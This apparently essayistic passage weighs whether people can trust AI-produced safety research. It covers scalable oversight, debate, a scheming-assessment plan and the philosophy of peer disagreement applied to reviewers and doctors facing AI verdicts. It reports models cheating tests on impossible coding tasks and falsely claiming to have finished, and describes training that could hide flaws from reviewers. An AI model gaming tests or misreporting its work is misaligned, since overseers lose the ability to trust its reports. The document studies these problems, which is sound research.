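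The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had run hundreds of experiments and done the engineering without human help, except with one software bug. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, often because of small tests on data they had made up or picked by hand. One agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal could work, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". Both agents stopped with more than half of their usage budget left.

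This is some evidence against assuming that skill at easily checked tasks carries over to tasks that are hard to check. The agents were good at writing and debugging code, which is easy to check, but bad at deciding what an experiment shows, which is harder to check and closer to what the four pages require. The evidence is limited because there were only two papers, and the reviewers were co-authors of the study who knew that an AI system had written what they were grading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways in a further run on one of the questions, but later models may do better.

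People weren't good at predicting where the agents would fail. Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve of their collaborators before the results were known, and nine of the eleven who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve. This didn't happen. Even specialists should be cautious about guessing p from their general impression of a system.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which were more critical than the agents themselves. The agents' own reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it listed them among many minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. One outside reviewing tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave its reviews too much weight.

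Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether the stricter AI reviewer was reliable, because both papers deserved rejection. A reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right about both. To find out whether the AI system can judge arguments like the four pages, the company would have to give it good arguments as well as bad ones, and somebody would have to know which were which.

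### Judging the output and judging the process

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. Suppose you want to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate. You could read it and check the equations, which is output-focused evaluation. You could also ask who wrote it and how they worked, which is process-focused evaluation. People usually do some of both.

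Carlsmith notes that you may have good evidence that a human colleague is mostly trying to do good research rather than to please you. Such evidence may be harder to get about an AI system. A reviewer who can skim a trusted colleague's argument might therefore have to read the same argument more closely if an AI system wrote it.

Carlsmith thinks of process-focused evaluation of AI systems as a problem of understanding generalisation, or how a system will behave on tasks where people can't judge its output well, given how it behaves where they can. The probability p in the carry-over calculation is a crude summary of the answer. Researchers can study generalisation by experiment, for example by training a system on one kind of question and testing it on another. They can also examine the system's internal workings to try to tell whether it follows an argument or responds to how the argument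 sounds.

Developers could also train a system to imitate a particular expert, whom Carlsmith calls Bob. If the system reliably did what Bob would do, people could trust it wherever they trust Bob. Nobody knows whether this would work, and Bob may not have produced enough work to train on. Even a perfect imitation would repeat Bob's mistakes, so the board would still need to know how reliable Bob is.

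### Using AI systems to evaluate AI systems

AI systems can also improve people's ability to evaluate work, which Carlsmith calls "scalable oversight." One method is decomposition, in which people and AI systems divide a large evaluation into smaller ones. The reviewer might separately ask whether the company ran the tests properly, whether the tests were independent and whether they resembled real use.

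In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judges. Each system has a reason to point out the other's mistakes, so the judge may only have to settle the step that decides the dispute. Suppose one system says the twenty tests are too similar, and the other denies it. They might narrow the dispute to whether tests 7 and 12 used nearly the same prompts. The reviewer can check that in a few minutes, even if they couldn't have found the problem alone.

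Debate helps less if the dispute is a matter of judgment. Both systems might accept every fact about the twenty tests and still disagree about how strongly the tests support a prediction about other situations. The human judge then has to answer the original question and may side with whichever system is more persuasive.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which Irving co-wrote, gives two reasons why current versions of these methods may not work for safety assessments. Some of the smaller questions will still need difficult judgments on which experts disagree. The answers will also be probabilities that depend on each other, and current methods don't specify how to combine them. Debate was designed to break a claim into deductive steps, so that the claim follows if every step is correct. The four pages' conclusion doesn't follow deductively from their evidence. But dividing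 the question can still help if the parts are easier to judge than the whole.

Carlsmith also doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new work in string theory, even if the task were split into small pieces and the workers could watch AI systems debate. He is more hopeful about judging AI research that is only as good as the best human experts' work, since people have experience evaluating research at that level. To find out how well debate works, researchers need questions with known answers, which are scarcer in areas like philosophy. Even if debate makes judges more accurate on checkable questions, it is again uncertain whether the improvement carries over to questions that cannot be checked.

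### Training for truth

Developers could try to make an AI system more truth-seeking by rewarding accuracy instead of approval. For hard-to-check questions, they have to train on a substitute task and hope the skill carries over. In an example from *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, developers want a system that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. They can't easily score the design, so they train the system to predict the results of existing honesty tests.

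The tasks look similar, and a system that learned to predict the results might understand what makes models honest. But it might learn only how models behave in those tests. If the tests don't measure honesty well, accurate predictions of their results won't help much. Developers also can't directly measure whether the training worked, because they can't score the task they care about.

The training is still useful, because a system that developers rewarded for accurate predictions is less likely to have learned flattery than one they rewarded for pleasing answers. That could raise the board's estimate of p, but it can't by itself show that p is above 56%.

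### Errors that nobody detects

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* mainly argues that people could trust AI-produced safety research and be badly wrong, even if the AI systems aren't trying to deceive anyone. The paper considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps assess whether the next one is safe. This assessment produces an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming, where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

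Making that estimate involves what the paper calls "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". These have no clear criteria for success, and people's judgment of them is systematically flawed. If reviewers made random mistakes, a company could hire more of them and go with the majority, but that doesn't help if most reviewers make the same mistake.

Training an AI system on reviewers' approval could make its remaining mistakes harder to find. Suppose the system writes 100 arguments, 30 of them flawed, and reviewers catch 20 of the flawed arguments and miss 10. Training might remove only the flaws they catch. The system would then be right more often, but reviewers would catch none of its mistakes, whereas they used to catch two in three. If they concluded from this that it no longer made any, they would be overconfident.

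The paper also says that AI-produced research could contain more errors than comparable human research, even after human review. Removing the detectable errors wouldn't have that effect by itself, so the claim depends on the paper's other reasons. AI agents may make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent writing a secret test for scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested. Agents may also use arguments that humans can't follow, or produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.

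The paper reports that on impossible coding tasks Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished in 29% of samples. These are serious failures, but researchers could count them only because they knew the tasks were impossible. Models do sometimes present bad work as good, but these figures don't measure how often they do so when nobody knows the right answer.

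Even if every piece of research is correct, people can combine the pieces badly. Suppose ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if a new model is safe as if it is scheming. If the results are independent, together they are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely if the model is safe, and someone who started with a 20% probability of scheming would end at about 0.02%.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten papers rest on the same false assumption, and that in this case the results would be just as likely whether or not the model was scheming. The ten results are then only about 10 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. The probability of scheming is about 2.5%, roughly a hundred times higher than it would be without that 10% chance. Ten more papers with the same assumption would hardly change it. The twenty tests in the four pages could have the same weakness,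 as could twenty AI reviewers trained on the same ratings.

In most sciences, later results expose such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 changed their minds. The paper argues that safety research can't rely on this kind of correction, because people might discover that an assessment was too optimistic only after releasing a dangerous system. This argument is most convincing for the few mistakes that would be catastrophic. Many smaller ones will still show up in weaker models, where people can correct them safely.

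Supporters of automated research can reply that, for some time, humans will still review the most important results and can adjust the instructions they give AI systems when they notice a repeated mistake. But this works only for mistakes they notice. Supporters can also say that most of the small judgments in a research project, such as how to plot a result, hardly affect its conclusion. This is probably true, though the judgment that matters in the four pages is a large one. Finally, they can argue that AI systems only need to match good human researchers, so developers can train them on those researchers' work. That might make a system about as reliable as those researchers, but it would share some of their systematic errors.

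Carlsmith is more hopeful. He thinks automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on scalable oversight, generalisation and models' internal workings, where people can evaluate the results fairly well. Better methods from these experiments would then help people evaluate work that is harder to check. He also expects companies to work hard on evaluation, because they need it to automate other sciences. He is cautiously optimistic that AI systems can reach the level of top human safety researchers without major conceptual advances that nobody can test, although he accepts that assembling the evidence into a safety case is partly a conceptual task.

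The two positions are closer than they look. Carlsmith doesn't claim that experiments can remove the need for a final judgment, and the paper itself proposes many experiments. In one, a team asks an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. The company could similarly plant flaws in arguments like the one in the four pages. If the AI system found 18 of 20 planted flaws and rarely objected to sound steps, the board would have a better reason to listen to it than fluency or agreement. But the testers can only plant kinds of flaws they have thought of, so the test would be least informative about mistakes that everyone overlooks.

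## What to believe when an AI system disagrees

Suppose the company runs the test with planted flaws and learns roughly how often the AI system judges such arguments correctly. The reviewer found the argument in the four pages sound, and the AI system found it flawed. The reviewer still has to use that figure to decide how confident to be in the argument. Conciliationists hold that when you disagree with a peer, you must move towards their opinion, while defenders of the steadfast view hold that you may sometimes keep your own.

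### Equal weight

In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) imagines that you and four friends agree to add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split the total evenly. You work out in your head that each person owes $43, and one of your friends gets $45. The two of you have done this many times, and when your answers differed, she was right as often as you were. Neither of you is especially tired tonight or feels unusually sure. Christensen thinks you should now give the two answers roughly equal credence.

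On Elga's equal weight view, when you learn that someone disagrees with you, your probability that you are right should be the one you would have given, before thinking the question through, to being right in a disagreement of that kind. You can take into account circumstances such as how much coffee each of you has had, but not the steps of your own reasoning. Despite its name, the view recommends equal weight only for peers, so if a friend can't think straight in hot weather, you should give their opinion less weight than your own on a hot day.

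Christensen argues that your new calculation leading to $43 doesn't give you a reason to favor your own answer. You always knew you would have some convincing reasoning in mind if the two of you disagreed, and you still expected to be wrong half the time. He compares the case to two watches of the same make and age, where yours reads 4:10 and your friend's reads 4:20. The difference gives you some reason to think your friend's watch is fast and just as much reason to think yours is slow, regardless of which one you are wearing.

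### From reliability to credence

For yes-or-no questions, a short formula gives the probability that the equal weight view asks for. Let h be the reviewer's reliability and a the AI system's. Assume that their errors are independent, that each is equally reliable on sound and flawed arguments, and that arguments of this kind are as likely to be sound as flawed. The two can disagree in only two ways. Either the reviewer is right and the AI system wrong, which has probability h(1 − a), or the AI system is right and the reviewer wrong, which has probability a(1 − h). So once they disagree,

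P(reviewer right) = h(1 − a) / [h(1 − a) + a(1 − h)].

If the reviewer and the AI system are both 80% reliable, the probability that the argument is sound is 0.5. If the reviewer is 70% reliable and the AI system 90%, it is 0.07/(0.07 + 0.27), or about 0.21, so the reviewer should now think the argument is probably flawed.

When two equally reliable judges disagree, their verdicts cancel out, and the reviewer should return to their starting credence. That credence should be 50% if sound and unsound arguments are equally common, but 20% if only one in five arguments of this kind is sound. Someone who reviews arguments written by people who want a product released might well start from a low figure.

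The reviewer probably doesn't know how reliable the AI system is. Suppose the reviewer is 70% reliable and the AI system is equally likely to be 90% or 50% reliable. The chance that only the reviewer is right is the average of 0.07 and 0.35, which is 0.21. The chance that only the AI system is right is the average of 0.27 and 0.15, which is also 0.21. When they disagree, the reviewer should therefore give each verdict a probability of 0.5, as they would if they knew the AI system to be 70% reliable. Only the AI system's average reliability matters for a single verdict, so uncertainty about its reliability is no reason to ignore it.

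An AI system that was only guessing would disagree with the reviewer half the time, and one that was 90% reliable would do so 34% of the time. The disagreement is therefore weak evidence that the AI system is guessing, and it lowers the probability that the system is 90% reliable from 50% to about 40%. Working out the answer for each possible reliability and averaging the results with equal weights ignores this change and gives about 0.45, which is wrong.

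When a question has more than two possible answers, two judges who disagree may both be wrong. Chaturvedi and Kashyap, in *Conciliation without Command*, imagine a mathematics problem with the options 23, 25, 28 and 29. You choose 28 and an equally reliable peer chooses 25. They point out that you should now think 25 more likely than 23 or 29. If each of you is right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes spread evenly over the wrong options, then 28 and 25 each have a probability of about 46%, and the probability that you are both wrong is about 8%.

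### Independence and the absurd bill

If a reviewer thinks an argument is sound and an AI system judges it flawed, the reviewer's own conclusion isn't enough reason to assume that the system is mistaken and disregard its verdict. An amateur could use the same reasoning to dismiss any number of experts.

Christensen rules out this move with an early version of the principle now called Independence. He argues that you should assess the possible explanations of a disagreement without relying on your reasoning about the disputed question. If your own error then explains the disagreement as well as the other person's error does, you should shift your opinion towards theirs.

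Christensen tests Independence on a stranger version of the restaurant case, in which your friend says that each person owes $450, more than the whole bill. Surely you don't have to take her answer seriously. But if you dismiss it because a share can't be larger than the total, you seem to be using the reasoning that Independence tells you to set aside.

His answer is that you are relying on a fact *about* your reasoning. You checked your answer against common sense, which is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and you have good reason to think that she didn't. Elga similarly says that, before doing the sum, you would have expected to be right in any disagreement where her answer struck you as insane. That expectation could change if she found your answer equally insane and each of you had been wrong in about half of such disputes.

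Being very confident isn't enough by itself to justify dismissing a disagreement. In another of Christensen's examples, your friend has one of a million lottery tickets, and the ticket's entry is the sum of three numbers printed on it. You add the numbers and find she has lost, which was almost certain anyway. Then she adds them and says she has won. Unless she is joking, you should become much less sure that she lost, because the mistake could as easily be yours. Lackey holds that how much you should change your view depends on the circumstances of the disagreement, but Chaturvedi and Kashyap think her view also needs something like Independence.

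If the AI system objects that the four pages rely on a single test, and the reviewer counts twenty, they can dismiss the objection, because counting is much more reliable than weighing evidence. If it objects that the twenty tests give weak support for the conclusion, the reviewer may find that absurd too, but they have no check comparable to the common-sense check on the bill. The reviewer and the system have weighed the same evidence and reached different results. When a claim is hard to check, calling the other verdict absurd often means only that you strongly disagree with it.

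### Demoting a peer because she disagrees

Philosophers are divided over whether a disagreement can itself show that someone isn't your peer. According to *Conciliation and Peer-Demotion in the Epistemology of Disagreement* (2012), conciliationists move toward the other person's view in proportion to the trust they gave that person beforehand, while their opponents allow some reactions that don't match that trust. The philosopher Richard Foley, whom Christensen quotes, holds that a conflict of opinion can defeat the trust you would otherwise give a stranger, because "by my lights, the person has become unreliable".

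Christensen grants that the disagreement is evidence that the other person has made a mistake, but it is also evidence that you have. In the earlier example, the AI system's chance of being a good judge fell from 50% to 40%, but the formula treated the reviewer's reliability as fixed at 70%. If the reviewer, too, is equally likely to be 90% or 50% reliable, the disagreement also lowers the reviewer's chance of being a good judge from 50% to about 40%. You may therefore lower your estimate of a peer's reliability because they disagree with you, as long as you also lower your estimate of your own.

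On Elga's reading, Independence requires you to set aside only your reasoning about the disputed question. If you and a friend disagree about abortion, you can still use your opinions about souls and rights to conclude that she is a poor judge of such matters. This lets him avoid concluding that people must suspend judgment on nearly everything controversial.

This answer would be risky for the reviewer. Suppose they have disagreed with the AI system about ten similar arguments, each time thinking it too pessimistic, and nobody has found out who was right. If they dismiss its verdict on the four pages because of those ten disagreements, they seem to be making the same mistake as in Elga's own horse-race example. The reviewer should at least set aside any opinion that rests on the same disputed way of weighing test results.

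### What the evidence supports

*More hope for conciliationism* (2025) notes that conciliationism has received "largely negative attention", including from philosophers who think it relies on false principles about knowledge and evidence. Kelly (2010) objects in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that giving both opinions equal weight leaves out what the original evidence supports.

Suppose two peers study the same evidence, and the first ends up with a credence of 0.8 in a claim while the second ends up with 0.2. On Kelly's reading of the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5. But suppose 0.2 is the reasonable credence given the evidence, so the second peer judged it well and the first badly overestimated how strongly it supports the claim. Kelly finds it implausible that both should change their credences by the same amount. After they talk, they still have the original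 evidence, along with two new facts about what each of them concluded from it. On the equal weight view, only those two facts determine what they should believe.

He also gives a case in which both peers are wrong in the same direction. The evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but one peer arrives at 0.9 and the other at 0.7. They then both move to the average, 0.8. Neither had good reason to be so confident, yet the equal weight view implies that 0.8 becomes reasonable as soon as they learn each other's credences.

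On Kelly's alternative, the Total Evidence View, your credence should reflect both the original evidence and the higher-order evidence from other people's opinions. (Lange's total evidence view is about deference rather than disagreement.) Even someone who judged the original evidence correctly should take other people's opinions into account. Kelly imagines a mathematician who has proved a famous conjecture. She shows the proof to several colleagues separately, and each of them, after studying it carefully, declares it unsound. Even though her proof is correct, she should be less confident in the conjecture than she was before she consulted them.

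Kelly seems right that someone who judged the evidence well has better support for their opinion than someone who judged it badly. But the reviewer can't tell which they have done. If they misread the four pages, the argument will look as sound to them as if they had read correctly. Chaturvedi and Kashyap, following Christensen, argue that even Kelly's view needs something like Independence. The mathematician's premises entail her conclusion, so it is hard to see why her colleagues' doubts should lower her confidence unless she sets the proof aside while considering them.

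The case of the two overconfident peers is harder to answer, but part of the problem is that their errors may not be independent. If the same misleading passage fooled both, their agreement adds little evidence, and a reviewer who knew that such passages often fool people could allow for that. The reviewer can still go back to the pages. If they find a definite mistake in the argument or in the AI system's objection, they have new evidence, and their credence can change again.

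Kelly's figure of 0.5 comes from averaging, and Elga denies that equal weight generally means averaging. *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?* (Jehle and Fitelson 2009) finds that the most obvious ways of making the view precise are untenable for Bayesians, who revise their credences by the rules of probability. One defect of averaging is that the result depends on whether peers average before or after they update on new evidence, and that order shouldn't matter. Suppose peers at 0.8 and 0.2 both receive a new piece of evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If they average first and then update, they end at 0.8. If they update first, they reach about 0.94 and 0.5, which average to 0.72. The formula for disagreement avoids this problem, but it requires figures for reliability.

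Kelly also imagines a weather machine that, like him and his peers, is right 70% of the time when it indicates rain. He thinks it would be odd if a peer's opinion could outweigh all the other evidence when the machine's equally reliable signal couldn't. A defender of equal weight could call the machine a "robot peer", but Kelly finds this somewhat desperate, since nobody would say that litmus paper believes a liquid is acid. The formula for disagreement treats the machine and the peer alike.

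### Reasons to stay put

David Enoch objects to treating yourself as a "truthometer", a device with a certain probability of tracking the truth, because you can't step outside your own point of view when you assess other people. Much of your evidence about a peer's reliability is her track record as *you* see it, and when she denies something you believe, that looks to you like a mistake on her record. Enoch concludes that you may trust yourself more than her during the disagreement, unless you have a particular reason for doubt.

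Fabienne Peter replies that a record kept in this way is misleading, because the mistake may be yours. According to Chaturvedi and Kashyap, she accepts that people can't help relying on their own faculties but denies that this entitles them to think their faculties are more reliable than other people's. The reviewer's situation supports her distinction. They have to use their own judgment to estimate how often they are wrong, as they would after a sleepless night, but the estimate can still come out low.

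Enoch has a point about the formula's limits. Someone has to decide what reliabilities to enter and whether the errors are independent, and for hard-to-check claims those decisions also require judgment. If the reviewer asked the AI system to make those decisions, the reviewer would still have to decide how far to trust its answer.

Another defence of steadfastness is that it can benefit a group. Cocchiaro and Trpin (2025), in *The puzzle of scientific disagreement*, point out that philosophers of science often approve of researchers who stick to their views. If two teams disagree about the cause of a rare disease, it may be better for each to pursue its own theory than for both to settle early on one that turns out to be false. Cocchiaro and Trpin think that steadfastness is often more appropriate when people expect further inquiry, and that conciliation fits better when there will be none,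 such as when two friends disagree about whether a passing car was a Jeep or a Land Rover.

The reviewer has to report before any further evidence comes in, so on this account they should conciliate. A researcher who wants to spend the next few years developing the argument in the four pages has more reason to persist, but they don't have to be confident that it's right. You can spend a year on a theory you think has a 30% chance of being true if finding out would be valuable enough.

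### Several AI systems against one person

Suppose that three AI systems call the argument flawed and the reviewer alone calls it sound. Each of the four judges is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that the three systems are right and the reviewer is wrong is 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024. The chance that the reviewer is right and all three systems are wrong is 0.8 × 0.2³ = 0.0064. If the argument was initially as likely to be sound as flawed, the odds are therefore 16 to 1 against the reviewer. If the three systems always make the same mistakes, they are in effect one judge, and the odds are 1 to 1.

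Even a small overlap moves the odds a long way towards 1 to 1. Suppose that the three systems behave as copies on a random 10% of arguments, so that all are right or all are wrong, and that their errors are independent on the rest. The odds against the reviewer then fall from 16 to 1 to about 5 to 1. If the systems behave as copies on half of the arguments, the odds are about 1.6 to 1.

An overlap of 10% would also be hard to detect. If researchers tested two of these systems on 500 arguments with known answers, they would expect both to be wrong on about 20 if the errors were independent and about 28 with the overlap, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Researchers can't count shared errors on hard-to-check arguments, and they can't safely estimate the overlap from easier ones, because a passage that is hard to judge may mislead every system in the same way.

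There is a little evidence that systems from different developers share weaknesses in this area, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed much as Claude Opus 4.8 did in the one extra run by Kirgis and colleagues. Kelly's mathematician approached her colleagues separately so that they wouldn't influence each other. The reviewer can do the same by hiding each system's answer from the others, but this won't remove mistakes that the systems learned from the same texts.

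A reviewer who wants another opinion, from a person or an AI system, should look for the judge least likely to make the same mistakes as the others, even if that judge is slightly less reliable.

### Is conciliation owed only to people?

So far the reason to move towards another judge's view has been that the judge may well be right. In 2013 Peter offered a different explanation, which Chaturvedi and Kashyap call the Accountability Thesis. She argued that peers who deliberate together are accountable to each other, and that a peer's claim gives you a different kind of reason to reconsider than ordinary evidence does.

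Peter draws on Stephen Darwall's account of moral demands. If someone is standing on your foot, you can tell them that pain is bad, which is a reason anyone could point out. You can also tell them to get off, which relies on your own standing to demand it. Peter thinks a peer who disagrees with you has a similar kind of standing.

If this were the only reason to conciliate, the reviewer would have no reason to move towards the AI system, assuming that it lacks the standing to make demands on anyone. Chaturvedi and Kashyap reject the thesis in a paper that *Synthese* accepted in 2026. They describe two equally good expert logicians, Gargi and Maitreyi. Gargi has a credence of 0.9 that a conclusion follows from some premises, and Maitreyi has a credence of 0.1. Gargi should move to 0.5. Now suppose that nobody disagrees with Gargi, but she learns that she has taken a drug, and that under its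 influence she has been right only half the time, however sure she felt. She should again move to 0.5, even though a drug has no standing to demand anything. Independence rules out her reasoning that her proof is correct and so the drug must not have affected her.

They also consider a peer who reached the opposite conclusion without knowing you were working on the question, and who may since have died. You have the same reason to doubt yourself as if the peer were in the room, but nobody is there to hold you to account.

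These cases show that you can have reason to conciliate without being accountable to anyone. They leave open whether live disagreement adds anything, and Chaturvedi and Kashyap don't deny that people who deliberate together may have obligations to one another. A reviewer might owe a hearing and a considered reply to a human colleague but not to the AI system. The reviewer's credence should still depend on how likely each of them is to be right.

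### When doctors and AI systems disagree

In 2022, Kempt and Nagel proposed a "rule of disagreement", under which another doctor should give a second opinion if an AI system's diagnosis contradicts that of the doctor in charge. They argue that two doctors, unlike a doctor and an AI system, can exchange reasons and share responsibility as equals.

By the earlier calculation, if the doctor and the system are equally reliable and disagree about a yes-or-no diagnosis, each is equally likely to be right. A second doctor who is 80% reliable and errs independently makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour of whichever side she supports. If the first doctor and the system are also 80% reliable, but the two doctors tend to make the same mistakes, her support for the first doctor shifts the odds less, while her support for the system still makes them 4 to 1.

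Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, find problems with this rule. A second opinion takes time that some patients don't have, and the second doctor may recommend a third course of action. The rule also treats agreement between the doctor and the system as unproblematic, although both may be wrong. Pozzi and colleagues call this "false confirmation", a term they take from Rosenbacke and colleagues, and it can make a doctor more confident in a mistake.

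False confirmation could matter a lot if errors overlap. Suppose a doctor and a system are each wrong in 20 cases out of 100. If their errors are independent, they disagree in 32 cases, and second opinions on those cases could catch 16 of the doctor's 20 mistakes. If they are both wrong in 15 cases, they disagree in only 10, and second opinions could catch 5 of the doctor's mistakes. The hospital would see few disagreements and might take this as a good sign. It could find some of the shared mistakes by also getting second opinions on a random sample of cases where the doctor and the system agree.

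Pozzi and colleagues also reject blanket rules that doctors should defer to the system or overrule it. Guidelines often require that a human be able to overrule an AI system but don't specify when the human should, and overruling can do harm. They cite a rollercoaster accident at the Alton Towers theme park that seriously injured five people after a human overruled a computerised safety system.

They propose that disagreement can be valuable and that doctors needn't always resolve it. They imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the patient's doctor, Dr. Parker, would rather monitor the patient without treatment. The system has compared the patient with many similar patients. Dr. Parker has seen that the patient is stable and has heard their worries about bleeding. The disagreement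 might lead her to choose a short course of blood thinners, which neither she nor the system had suggested.

This describes well how disagreement can help, by drawing attention to evidence that one side lacked. But the case is invented, so it is no evidence that such compromises are better for patients. A short course might give too little protection against clots and still cause bleeding. The benefit comes from looking at the case again, as in Hirmiz's idea of the system as a nudge, and a second look could equally well lead Dr. Parker to one of the original options.

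Pozzi and colleagues conclude that hospitals shouldn't adopt a single protocol for disagreements, because disagreements have different sources. The two sides may have different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently or care about different outcomes. The formula for disagreement is only suited to cases where they weigh the same evidence differently. Where the evidence differs, as with the ten unreported tests, the reviewer should follow Lange's suggestion and share the evidence before calculating anything. Suppose instead that both put the chance that the argument is sound at 60%, but the reviewer thinks this is high enough for a release and the AI system recommends waiting. They then disagree about how much risk the company should take, and no figure for their reliability as judges of arguments can settle that.

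## Disagreement over standards, and norms that conflict

The formula for disagreement treats the reviewer and the AI system as two judges answering the same question, each with some chance of being wrong. It assumes they agree on what good judgment is, but the AI system might weigh test results by standards the reviewer doesn't share. Philosophers also dispute whether anyone has to move towards a peer's opinion, which seems to put the formula itself in doubt. And many people demand more from an AI system than from a colleague before they will listen to it.

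Any of these might be a reason to give the AI system's verdict less weight, or only a reason to be less certain how much weight it deserves. On a single verdict, a system that is equally likely to be 90% or 50% reliable deserves the same weight as one known to be 70% reliable. But if the company relies on the first system for three separate decisions, the chance that all three verdicts are wrong is 6.3%, compared with 2.7% for the second, because the same weakness would affect all three. Uncertainty about the weight is therefore a reason to keep checking a system and to avoid staking many decisions on it.

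### One body of evidence, two rational opinions

Suppose the reviewer and the AI system accept all the same facts about the twenty tests. They can still reach different credences without either of them breaking a rule of probability. The reviewer started out thinking that the model was as likely as not to behave well in new situations, and thinks the results are four times as likely if the model will behave well as if it won't, so the reviewer's credence is now 0.8. The AI system's answer fits starting odds of 1 to 4 and results that are only twice as likely, which gives odds of 1 to 2, or a credence of about 0.33.

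The strongest version of uniqueness, which Martin Justin discusses in *More hope for conciliationism*, holds that a body of evidence allows at most one fully rational response. On this view, if two people disagree about the same evidence, at least one of them has responded badly to it. Permissivism holds that a body of evidence can allow several fully rational responses. Subjective Bayesians are permissivists because they let people start with any credences that obey the rules of probability, as long as they update them by those rules when new evidence arrives.

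If permissivism is right, the two opinions may both be rational, in which case the disagreement doesn't show that anyone reasoned badly. Justin argues that conciliationism should be about accuracy instead. If the model does go on behaving well, 0.8 was closer to the truth than 0.33, even if both credences were rational. He therefore needs only a weaker form of uniqueness, on which at most one credence is the most accurate. This is almost trivial, since the most accurate credence in a true claim is always 1. It doesn't help anyone choose between two careful judges, but it does show that permissivism doesn't justify ignoring one of them.

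A permissivist reviewer also has to explain why they prefer their own standards to others that are equally rational. Holding those standards gives them no evidence about how the model will behave. They could reply that their standards lead to accurate opinions more often, but this is a claim about reliability and needs the same support as any other. So permissivism makes the weight of the AI system's verdict harder to estimate, though not lower, because the reviewer can no longer tell who is more accurate by finding out who reasoned badly.

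### When the two sides share too little

Robert Fogelin's 1985 essay "The Logic of Deep Disagreements" describes a kind of conflict that is harder to resolve. He thought ordinary arguments work because the people arguing share many background beliefs and agree on how to settle a dispute. In a deep disagreement, the two sides' underlying principles clash, so neither can offer a reason that the other has to accept. Fogelin gave abortion as one example, and he concluded that argument couldn't resolve such disagreements even when neither side was biased or careless.

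The dispute about the four pages is hard to settle because the evidence isn't available yet, but it probably isn't deep in this sense. If the model misbehaved a year after release, the reviewer and the AI system would presumably both count that against the prediction of good behaviour. Two people who disagree about abortion may have no future result that both would accept as evidence.

In Elga's abortion example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and about nearly everything connected with it, such as whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants. Even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion itself, her views on the connected questions lead her to expect Beth to be wrong about abortion, and Beth expects the same of Ann. Neither counts the other as a peer, so the equal weight view doesn't require them to move toward each other's position.

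One objection is that this lets anyone dismiss dissent. The more someone disagreed with you, the less you would have to listen to them, and a sect with strange opinions on everything could ignore everyone else. To prevent this, one might require Ann to set aside the whole cluster of connected questions when judging Beth's reliability. Elga replies that once Ann has set aside so much, there is no definite fact about how reliable she would think Beth is. In the restaurant case, the friends can set aside tonight's sum and still judge each other by years of past bills.

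This explains why Ann doesn't owe Beth equal weight, but it gives Ann no reason to think herself the better judge. King's principle for sceptics would count against both of them. Ann is also likely to overcount Beth's mistakes. If Beth's six apparent mistakes all follow from one disputed premise about what a person is, she and Ann have had only one disagreement, which an equally good judge would lose half the time. Losing six independent disputes in a row would be much stronger evidence against Beth, because an equally good judge would do so only one time in 64. The reviewer's ten past disagreements with the AI system might likewise all come from one difference over how much test results prove.

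Justin suggests that what someone has to set aside in a disagreement depends on what they counted the other person a peer about, which can be more than the disputed question but less than everything they believe. In his example, Rory, a copy-editor, has just read an article about the fourteenth-century plague when her colleague Max says he doesn't believe the plague happened. Rory had counted Max as a peer on commonly known history. Justin thinks she therefore can't dismiss him by appealing to what everyone learned at school, but she can appeal to the article, which goes beyond what they both know. Similarly, if the reviewer counted the AI system as a peer at weighing test results, they would have to set aside all their opinions about how to weigh the results, but not what they know about how the company ran the tests.

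Sharing few standards with an AI system thus mostly makes a reviewer less certain how much weight to give its judgment. It lowers that weight only if the reviewer has a reason from outside the dispute to think the system's standards are worse.

### Standards that come from training

An AI system's training is a reason to ignore its standards only if that training did not tend to favour accurate ones. People's standards come from upbringing and education, and nobody ignores them just for that. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, gives grounds for thinking that whether training favours accurate standards depends on the kind of question.

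Carlsmith discusses how people extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, someone deciding whether medical experiments on pigs are permissible has to apply moral ideas beyond the cases that shaped them. Carlsmith thinks there may be no objectively correct way to do this. People may still want it done a particular way because that way is theirs, even if they can't describe it well. Teaching an AI system ethics could then be more like raising it in a culture than teaching it mathematics. Different people might also extend the same concept differently, so someone would have to decide whose way the system should learn.

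Carlsmith contrasts this with safety cases. Even alien species would plausibly arrive at similar ways of arguing about whether a new technology is safe, because some ways of reasoning lead to better predictions than others. People can also get indirect feedback by checking safety cases for less dangerous releases, but ethics never provides such results. Carlsmith doesn't claim that the division is neat, and suggests in a footnote that human habits may also determine whether some concepts outside ethics survive changes in science.

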